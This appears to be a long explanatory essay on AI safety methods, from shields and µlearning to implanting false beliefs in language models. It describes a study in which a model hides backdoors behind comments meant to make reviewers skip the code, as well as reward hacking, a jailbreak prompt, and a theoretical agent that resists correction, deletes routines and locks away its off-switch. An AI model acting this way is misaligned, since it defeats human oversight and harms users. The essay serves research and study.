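Fulton and Platzer's solution is to start with more than one model. An engineer who changes B from 8 to 4 must also change the controller's rule for when to brake, and then prove the new combination safe. A verification-preserving model update does all of this together, turning a model and the script that proves it safe into a new model and its own proof script.

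Fulton and Platzer built a small library of such updates. One replaces an unknown parameter with a measured number. Another adds noise to the equations and widens the controller's safety margins to match. A third models a stationary obstacle as moving in a circle and has the controller keep clear of the whole circle. The most ambitious needs no initial model. It takes recorded data and a safety requirement, finds linear equations that fit the data, and derives a controller and a proof from them.

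Designers run these updates in advance, because they take a lot of computing. While the system operates, an algorithm called µlearning (model update learning) chooses among the resulting models. At each step, it does the following:

1. It discards every model whose monitor rejects the last observed result.
2. It lists the actions that are safe according to all the models that remain.
3. It lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm choose from that list.

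Suppose the car starts with three models of its brakes.

| Braking in the model | Gap needed at 20 m/s | Speed after braking for 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 19.2 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 33 m | 19.4 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 19.6 m/s |

At first, the car has to keep a 50 m gap because only that gap is safe in all three models. If it touches the brakes and slows to 19.2 m/s, it discards two of the models and can close the gap to 25 m. If it slows only to 19.6 m/s, it keeps the 50 m gap.

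Fulton and Platzer prove that µlearning never leads to an unsafe state if one of the initial models is accurate. The accurate model's monitor accepts whatever actually happens, so the algorithm never discards that model. Every action the algorithm takes must therefore be safe according to the accurate model, which means the action is actually safe.

A more active version sometimes requires an action that will rule out a model. If every state offers, for each wrong model, an action that would expose it and is safe under all the models, the probability that a wrong model survives falls to zero over time. This partly solves the problem of safe exploration that Meulemans and colleagues left open. Unlike a robot that uses Thompson sampling, the car tests its brakes only in ways that are safe under every remaining model. But someone has to supply a list of models that includes the true one.

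### What the experiments showed

Fulton and Platzer tested µlearning on a simulated adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic in front. An unknown factor p multiplied the car's acceleration relative to the vehicle ahead. The learner trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps each. The simulation drew a new p at random for each episode and held it constant throughout.

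µlearning had no crashes. An earlier method that Fulton and Platzer had published in 2018, Justified Speculative Control, had 204 more crashes over the same training. µlearning also collected substantially more reward, so its caution did not come at the expense of the task.

In a second simulation, a car had to cross a junction with another car in it, then pass a pedestrian who might stay on the pavement or step onto a crossing. µlearning restored its full set of models when the car moved from the first task to the second, so evidence about the other car did not rule out anything the pedestrian might do.

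These results confirm that the algorithm provides the theorem's guarantee when the theorem's assumption is met. They are little evidence of how often the assumption would be met on a real road, because Fulton and Platzer wrote both the simulated world and the models. They also translated the monitors into Python by hand, although they point to a verified way of doing this.

### When every model is wrong

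Suppose the road is so slippery that the brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s². After 0.1 seconds of braking, the car is moving at 19.7 m/s, and all three monitors reject their models. Unlike a Bayesian agent whose prior excludes the truth, the car can detect that all its models are wrong.

In Fulton and Platzer's published algorithm, an action is available if it is safe according to every remaining model. When no models remain, every action passes this test, including full acceleration. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes an accurate model, but a designer who copied the algorithm without adding a fallback would leave the car unrestricted when it had no model of the road left.

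A road that changes causes a different problem, because µlearning never takes back a model it has discarded. If the car rules out ice in the morning and drives onto ice in the afternoon, it will still keep a 25 m gap. It has a built-in belief that the road will not change, which no designer intended. Restoring all the models helps only if the car knows when to do it, as it did at the pedestrian crossing.

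The designers could instead include a model in which braking can vary between 4 and 8 m/s² from one moment to the next. That model would be accurate in both the morning and the afternoon. But driving on dry roads could never rule it out, so the car would always have to keep a 50 m gap, even on dry roads.

### Shields

Shielding is a simpler method that uses one fixed model. A shield is a program that checks a learning agent's actions and blocks unsafe ones before they reach the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent should learn to heat the water cheaply without letting the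 tank overflow or run dry.

To find the unsafe actions, a program treats the problem as a game in which the environment is the agent's opponent and may choose any flows within those limits. The program works out from which states the agent could stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of the fastest inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill the tank. It also blocks closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty the tank. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

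In the tank simulation, the shielded agents found the best policy considerably faster than the unshielded ones. Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive around a block. Without a shield, the car was still hitting walls at the end of training. When a shield corrected its actions without penalty, it learned faster and never crashed.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. With the second arrangement, the agent may learn something false. If it tries to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps the valve closed, and the agent credits the good result to its own choice, it will learn that opening the valve at 95 litres works well. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield will replace the action every time, but it means that nobody can ever remove the shield. They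 also describe penalizing the agent for the blocked action, which teaches it to avoid that action but does not guarantee that it will.

The shield has the same weakness as the empty set of models. If a pipe bursts and 3 litres a second flow out, the tank behaves in a way that the model excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues count this as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in worlds that match the model. The game enters what they call a paradise state, where the agent has won whatever it does, and the shield no longer blocks any action.

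*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that makes shields easier to build. It generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world, so the user doesn't have to write or even see it. In one test, the agent had to cross a slippery floor without sliding into lava, and in another it had to avoid an opponent. The software computes the shield once, before training, and the user sets how much risk the shield allows. The software can generate the model because the grid world is itself a program, so it could not do the same for a real icy road.

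### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI systems in general. Their "guaranteed safe AI" requires a developer to supply a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They argue that testing alone is too weak. A car that drives a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that may change if other drivers become more aggressive around it.

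"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 1, the model is a trained network that simulates the world but can't be interpreted by people. At level 3, human experts have checked a model of causes and probabilities, and at level 4, the model has been proved to be a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A program that sorts a list correctly could meet such a specification, but whether a system "does not hit anybody" depends on the world it operates in.

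A planner can apply a constraint in a learned world model too, by rejecting any plan that the model predicts will violate it. But a network trained only on dry roads would approve a 25 m gap on ice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. Planning can make this worse. If a model wrongly approves one plan in 1,000, a planner that compares 100,000 plans will find about 100 wrongly approved ones, and it will choose one of them if that plan has the highest predicted reward. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a probability distribution over many models instead of trusting one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal, and describes them as still hard to construct.

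Uncertainty about the model limits the guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a car that makes ten decisions a second and an ε of one in a million, this comes to about 96.5% over an hour. The true figure may be much higher, because a wrong prediction need not cause a crash. But to prove that fewer than one hour in a million ends in a crash, the designers would need an ε below about one in 36 billion and a way to verify that they had achieved it.

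An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. But their approach requires a model that people can understand, and the AI's model might be accurate but unreadable. They themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret.

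To model people, they suggest listing a range of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and proving the system safe for each one. A car would then have to be safe whether a pedestrian waits, walks or runs. As with the variable road, a wider range makes the guarantee more reliable but the car slower.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, a programme called Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. Under the plan in ARIA's call for proposals (2025), AI systems and human experts would build a "gatekeeper", made of a formal world model, safety specifications and several machine learning components, to control the risks of other AI agents. In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine learning team. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded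 AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

Under its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, by Ammann, the programme moves £18 million from training models to building tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also concedes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

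### What cheaper proofs change

Dalrymple's expectation about proofs has largely come true. Kleppmann explained in *Prediction* (2025) that language models suit the work because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so it does not matter if the model makes things up. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, where testing programs feed input to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Experts had taken years to prove that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, matches its specification.

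Each proof shows that a program will finish without a crash or a memory error on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. It assumes that the program is single-threaded and runs on a modelled RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux behaves as modelled. These assumptions are much safer than the one about brakes, because people designed the processor and wrote down what each instruction should do. Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out.

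A proof checker can't verify that a model matches the system it is supposed to describe. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives examples from a benchmark that asked language models to describe real software in a formal language. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. When asked to describe Etcd's implementation of the Raft protocol, Claude essentially reproduced the textbook version from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's implementation.

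The statement to be proved can also be formalized incorrectly. Tolmach and Klaus describe a program that had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The program made x a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise. The false claim became provable in the same way that every action counted as safe once the car had no models left. A language model under pressure to prove a car safe could similarly add the assumption that roads are always dry, and the checker would accept the proof.

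Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, and she wants tools that help people inspect these. Her programme also includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model, much as ModelPlex does.

Each model in µlearning needs its own verified controller. If designers can easily prove controllers safe, they can start with a hundred possible braking strengths instead of three, which makes the true value more likely to be among them. But all hundred models may still assume that the obstacle stays where it is. Learning that it sometimes rolls towards the car requires observing the road.

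## Beliefs trained into language models

Fulton and Platzer's car stores its belief about its brakes as a number, B, so its designers can find the belief and change it. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and none of them is the probability that brakes work on ice. The only probabilities the model computes explicitly are for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible token i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

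P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

with the sum running over all tokens. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so training never brings a token's probability to exactly zero. A programmer could delete a token from the list, but this would remove a word and leave the belief. A model that thinks cakes bake at 350 °F and can't write "350" can still recommend a moderate oven.

Designers therefore have nowhere to enter a probability of zero and can only instill a belief through training. More training can change such a belief, so in Nardo's terms it is free and not a hinge. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts.

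### Three ways to implant a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of implanting false facts in language models, mostly using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, and sorted them by their likely plausibility to the model.

| Kind of false fact | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
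| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some training data, but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | General knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, they wrote a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact was true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences. This deals with the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about the basement, that most facts are linked to many others. For instance, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, either the Earth's year has a different length or something else keeps it the same, and the universe context can specify which.

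The simplest method is prompting, which does not change the model's weights. Claude wrote 20 system prompts (instructions a model reads before a conversation starts) and tried to make each as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the most effective one.

The next method, AlphaEdit, changes selected weights directly, treating part of the network as a store that links keys to values. To make the model output that Rome is the capital of France, it finds the network's internal representation of France and links it to "Rome" instead of "Paris". This suits facts that fit into one short sentence. For longer stories, the researchers split the universe context into single claims. Some short claims lacked necessary context, such as "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%", which does not identify the amendment. In longer claims, the representation that AlphaEdit uses as a key also picked up the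 surrounding words. Adding many differently worded edits for each claim did not reliably help.

Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on generated text. It has four steps:

1. A language model lists types of document in which the fact could appear, such as textbooks and news articles, and thinks up specific documents of each type.
2. It writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.
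3. The researchers put a short tag at the top of each one and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the target model to predict this text, leaving out the tag.

In the last step, training adjusts the weights to reduce

−Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. Suppose a document tells bakers to set the oven to 450 °F, and the model gives "450" a probability of 0.01. That token adds 4.6 to the sum. Once the model gives it a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1. Nobody instructs the model to believe anything about ovens. It learns to predict documents from a world where cakes bake at 450 °F, and the researchers then check whether it has also come to act as if it lived there. The documents for one fact come to about 20 million tokens, and generating them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

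### Using the fact and defending it

Slocum and colleagues first tested whether the model used an implanted fact when nobody mentioned it. For the fact about cakes, they asked the model for a program to run a smart oven, advice on safety in commercial kitchens and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on the fact only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

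Prompting and synthetic documents passed these tests for most facts, but less reliably for egregious ones. One set of documents claimed that traders unconsciously place their orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. Llama then wrote this effect into the code of a trading program and advised a university to teach its finance students neuroscience. The belief in an inverse cube law changed some of Llama's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

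The methods' results differed more when the researchers challenged what the models had been taught. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, with 59% voting against it. The researchers implanted the false claim that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. They then told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model and the edited model both answered that the amendment had failed. The model trained on documents answered that it had passed with 52% of the vote.

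When researchers told the model that its answer contained a falsehood and asked it to find the mistake, it quibbled about whether the courts were still blocking an abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. In a separate test, Claude spent four turns pointing out contradictions, and the model defended the result with details about turnout in rural counties.

Slocum and colleagues chart the success rates without printing them, so the table gives only the overall pattern.

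| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and reasoning that depend on the fact | Mostly passes | Mostly fails | Mostly passes |
| Instruction to doubt recent training | Belief drops sharply | Fails | Belief drops slightly |
| Criticising a text that states the fact | Belief drops sharply | Fails | Belief holds, except for the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | Often gives way | Fails | Usually holds |

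The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They then told it to look for contradictions and made it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of their methods for lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the beliefs. On the topics tested, the model switched between the false version and the true one during its reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one case, it noted that people commonly recommend baking cakes at 350 °F but still settled on 450 °F.

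This is only partly reassuring for a designer, since 1,200 tokens is about two pages of text. Qwen mostly repeated itself after that, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that nobody had trained such models to question their own deeply held beliefs. A model with that training might be better at questioning them.

Across several model families, from 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models believed the implanted facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study, was among the easiest to convince. Wang and colleagues found about the same level of belief in three Claude models of increasing ability. But all of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and Wang and colleagues warn that more advanced ones might recover the truth by introspection or from a better understanding of the world.

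### What the network represents as true

A model could say that the amendment passed while its internal workings still marked the claim as false. Researchers look for such marks with a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If h is the list of activations for a statement, the probe computes

σ(w · h + b),

where σ is the same function as in Nardo's siblings network. Training chooses w and b so that the result is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

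Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on general knowledge and then gave it pairs of statements, one with the implanted fact and one with the original. When a model had been trained on documents, the probe labelled the implanted statement true and the original false for most facts, though not the most egregious. But it did the same when a model had been prompted with the facts, and prompted models abandon them when pressed. Such a probe may therefore track what a model currently treats as true, which can change within a conversation.

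They designed a harder test for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 60 facts. They had implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and left the other 20 alone. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The implanted true facts matter because without them the probe could succeed by recognising which facts came from synthetic documents.

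This probe identified most of the false facts, whichever method had implanted them. Among the false events implanted by training on documents, it missed all of those set after the end of the training data and three of the five set before it. By this measure, the model represented the events the probe missed in the same way as true facts it had learned.

The model may still believe an implanted fact that the probe detects. The researchers found that the probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the model may have stored their claims as surprising but true. A capable model that knew about the method might still use the trace that the probe detects to work out which of its beliefs were implanted.

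### Facts that stay brittle

Language models trained on egregious falsehoods tend to apply them in one setting and reject them in another. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, under which doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. Haiku used this law to solve a physics problem, but chose the inverse square law when the researchers described both laws in full and asked which was more likely to be true.

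This side-by-side comparison was the strictest of their four tests. The others were a multiple-choice question about the fact, another with the true and false versions among the options, and an open question. Scores on the comparison were highest for events after the training data ended, lower for earlier events, and lowest for egregious falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues found the same weakness and reported that neither prompting nor documents produced strong belief in egregious falsehoods on this test.

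Designers can partly predict which false facts a model will come to believe when trained on them. Before this training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer when the true one was also an option. That probability explained around 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were less predictive. The model therefore behaves a little as if it had a prior, though nobody can edit that prior directly.

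Even a brittle belief can serve a designer's purpose. Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that human reviewers always skip code below a comment that tells them to ignore it. They then instructed the model to hide backdoors, meaning secret ways in, in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes added such comments, which in principle would lead reviewers to its backdoors, even though it nearly always recognised the claim as false in the side-by-side comparison. The training may not have been needed, since putting the claim in the prompt had the same effect. Wang and colleagues also point out that it may be enough to make a model less sure of the truth about how closely people monitor it, without making it certain of a false claim.

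### What makes the documents work

To find out which features matter, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents, which were often vague, sometimes contradicted the universe context and had placeholders instead of names. Claude then improved one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context or having them state the fact more directly helped a great deal. Making them more realistic helped much less.

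A correction by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened belief. They later discovered that the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed this, revision helped only modestly.

Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all also made little difference to how strongly the models believed them, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened their belief on some tests.

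Keeping the total at 40,000 documents but writing them from a wider range of instructions greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related reasoning, though it hardly changed the answers to direct questions. A model trained only on paraphrases of one text can repeat the claim about ovens but fail to apply it when reasoning about a maintenance budget.

Models usually came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though egregiously false claims needed more. For the claim about code reviewers, belief on open questions was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000. Højmark and colleagues used only about 4,600 documents for each belief about a grader, but their documents were longer, at about 10 million tokens in total.

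Training this narrow also makes a model bring up the implanted fact where it is irrelevant. For example, a model trained on one set of documents, about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug to someone asking about careers in health policy. The ordinary web pages and the tag are meant to prevent this. Since every synthetic document starts with the tag, the model learns to raise the subject after a tag and mostly not to raise it otherwise. Højmark and colleagues omitted both precautions because they wanted the belief to be readily available. Omitting them makes it slightly easier for a model to recognize the belief as implanted, but they found no clear case of this in their models' outputs.

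Training a belief into a model may also change its other beliefs. *what happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a model with 3 billion weights adjusted related beliefs to fit an implanted one, as intended, but also changed unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion weights mostly kept its unrelated beliefs but did not always adjust the related ones. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their answers less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected their results on a task that tested for gender bias.

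Wang and colleagues trained a model on false instructions for dangerous projects, such as making ricin, and then checked for wider damage. When they used a long prompt to get past the model's refusals, it almost always gave the false instructions, such as a Molotov cocktail recipe with orange juice and mint. Its general abilities hardly changed, but its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

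### Believing and playing along

A model that was only pretending to hold a belief would also pass many of these tests. A model told to pretend that cakes bake at 450 °F will give that temperature in answer to open questions and choose it over 350 °F from a list. A designer therefore can't tell from those answers alone whether the model believes the claim or is following an instruction.

Slocum and colleagues tried this. Their pretending model did well on both types of question, but did badly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The model trained on documents hardly changed its answers. The researchers then described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. Developers train models to avoid harm, so a pretending model has a reason to stop pretending in these situations. For subtle falsehoods and events before the end of the training data, the pretending model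 gave the false answer much less often than the document-trained model did.

This is decent evidence that training a model on documents does more than make it pretend to believe them, at least when the claims are plausible. It is weaker evidence about a model that is good at pretending, because the test assumes that a model that is only pretending will stop when continuing would cause harm.

Training can also teach a model to pretend to hold a belief. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and false. When asked, the model recognised such documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted every kind of false fact except the egregious ones. In another experiment, they trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model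 no longer held the beliefs. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

A model that recognises synthetic documents may therefore be less of a problem for designers than one that treats them as a script. Llama rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written but believed them anyway. Training it beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a description of the method did not change this.

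### Drift during use

A belief trained into a language model can still change in response to what the model reads, unlike a prior of zero, which no evidence can change. Slocum and colleagues gave their models a simulated task with a web search tool that returned a detailed account of the true facts. The models' belief in the implanted facts fell substantially, and by much more than when the researchers told them to scrutinise their beliefs. An agent that looks things up could easily come across such an account.

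The original Llama, which had no implanted belief, also often accepted the false account when the tool returned it. So the models may have been following an authoritative text more than weighing evidence about gravity or Kansas. Either way, a designer who relied on an implanted belief would have to keep the agent away from good descriptions of the truth.

Opinions a model acquired in normal training can drift too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them talk or read, and then asked the same question again. For the conversations, they paired models from different companies for ten rounds, using 30 moral dilemmas and 30 queries about safety. The two models either debated, each defending a side, or one tried to persuade the other. For the solitary tasks, the questions were about political issues, and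 the models read long texts or did their own research online.

They also measured behaviour by giving the models tasks in which each available action implied a position. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage for behaviour.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
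| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |

The questions had two possible answers, so a model answering at random would change its answer half the time. GPT-5 changed its answer slightly more often than that after a debate, and nearly three quarters of the time after another model tried to persuade it with factual arguments. Models changed fewer answers after reading, and Grok 4 had the largest shift, at 27.2%.

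Claude's behaviour changed more than its stated beliefs in both kinds of conversation, while GPT-5's behaviour changed less than its stated beliefs. Stated beliefs mostly shifted in the first few rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A developer who checked only a model's stated beliefs after a long conversation could miss some of the change in its behaviour.

The implanted facts look stable compared with these figures, since they usually survived four turns of hostile debate. But the two studies used different models and different kinds of question, and most people would expect a good argument to change a view about a moral dilemma more easily than a memory of an election result. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, and they acknowledge that safety applications may need systems of connected beliefs, or beliefs about values.

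### Survival under further training

Developers often keep training a model after implanting a belief in it. Wang and colleagues note that many methods for removing knowledge leave the true information in the model's weights, where a little more finetuning can bring it back. They propose a stricter test for implanted beliefs, in which researchers train the model to tell its implanted facts from its real ones. If the model cannot learn to do this, the implanted belief passes and would be much harder to undo by accident.

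In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a belief could control what a model learns from later training. They studied reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment. One known remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but it doesn't start misbehaving in other ways.

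Jose and Stastny tried to provide this protection by instilling a belief, so that nobody would have to intervene in later training. During midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and finetuning, they added synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably and approved more of their own hacks. But they still became strongly misaligned after reinforcement learning taught them to hack. Inoculation prompting prevented this in the same setting.

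A developer who had only questioned these models before reinforcement learning would have concluded that they held the belief. Jose and Stastny found that documents could steer later learning predictably when they added a new association, but worked less well and had unpredictable effects when they had to override an existing one, such as the link between reward hacking and bad character.

Documents worked better in Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Li and colleagues trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a statement of how a model should behave, before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models given identical finetuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed. The method substantially reduced harmful actions by models working as agents. Documents probably worked better here because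 the finetuning left room for more than one interpretation, and the documents only had to favour one of them.

A model's belief that it cannot influence its own reward would probably be hard to protect. Reinforcement learning on a flawed task rewards the model whenever it finds a way to influence its reward, which would train it to act against the belief. The belief that nobody will press its off-switch may be easier to protect, because ordinary training tasks rarely involve an off-switch.

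Developers could also try to put a belief back after other training has weakened it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares synthetic document finetuning and midtraining with grafting, in which developers train one version of a model and add the resulting change in its weights to another version:

W_new = W_later + (W_trained − W_original).

Developers could in principle graft the belief again after each round of training, much as Holtman's agent rebuilds its planning world at every step. Holtman's change is the same each time by construction, but developers would have to test a grafted belief again after every round.

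## Whether an agent that can change itself keeps its built-in beliefs

When developers add a belief back into a model after each round of training, they decide what goes into the model. An agent that rewrites its own code, edits its own instructions or builds a successor makes that decision itself and may leave the belief out.

### Why an agent would keep its goals and beliefs

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a theorem. Each action in the paper's model has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change to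 itself at any time, so the model overstates what a real agent could do.

Whether the agent changes itself depends on how it values its actions. In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, and a bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that, by its original utility function, the agent averages 0.6 per step when it plays properly and would average 0.1 if it stopped caring about winning. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the agent can enter the command in the same step as a move. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value the command.

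| Agent | Utility function it judges the future by | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of playing on | Value of entering the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at the time | Either the present or the new one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command and may then care only about surviving. The ignorant agent does not foresee that the command will change how it plays, so it is indifferent to entering it and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that the command would make it play badly, so it leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it switches to will also choose optimally by its original utility function. A realistic agent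 can still rewrite itself to run faster, but it will resist correction by its designers, like the agent that avoided its user and went on gathering rocks.

The same reasoning protects many beliefs, because an agent can treat a successor with different beliefs as one with a different policy. Suppose the can-collecting robot is certain that its arm cannot affect the camera, and it considers a successor that is unsure. The successor would spend half an hour a day holding cans up to the lens to find out. The robot collects 10 cans an hour and is certain that these tests would achieve nothing, so it expects the successor to collect five fewer cans a day and rejects it.

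A dogmatic prior is even better protected. The robot that is 99% sure of hell expects far more reward from collecting cans than from going to the camera. A successor without this belief would go to the camera, so the robot has a strong reason not to build one. It also has a reason to delete any routine that makes it explore. Everitt and colleagues note that exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. If designers added Thompson sampling to overcome the dogmatic prior, the robot might delete the sampling routine before it had any effect.

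### What certainty leaves unprotected

The proof for realistic agents depends on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that every observation has a positive probability, which extreme priors violate. Under this assumption, a successor that would act worse than the present agent after even one possible observation has a strictly lower expected value, so the agent won't choose it. But if the agent gives an observation probability zero, its successor can respond to that observation in any way without lowering the expected value.

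Everitt and colleagues mention a related limit, which is that a later policy may act badly in situations the agent should never reach. They consider this harmless because the agent never gets there. But an agent that is certain of something false can get into situations it considers impossible.

Suppose the robot is certain that nobody will ever press its off-switch, and a small routine keeps this belief fixed. Without the routine, the robot would act the same until it saw unmistakable signs that somebody was about to press the switch. It would then lock the switch away, which in the earlier example was worth 30 cans. Let p be the robot's probability that nobody will press the switch today, s the number of cans it saves per day by deleting the routine, and g what it would gain from the deletion if somebody did try to press the switch. Deleting the routine is worth

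s + (1 − p)g.

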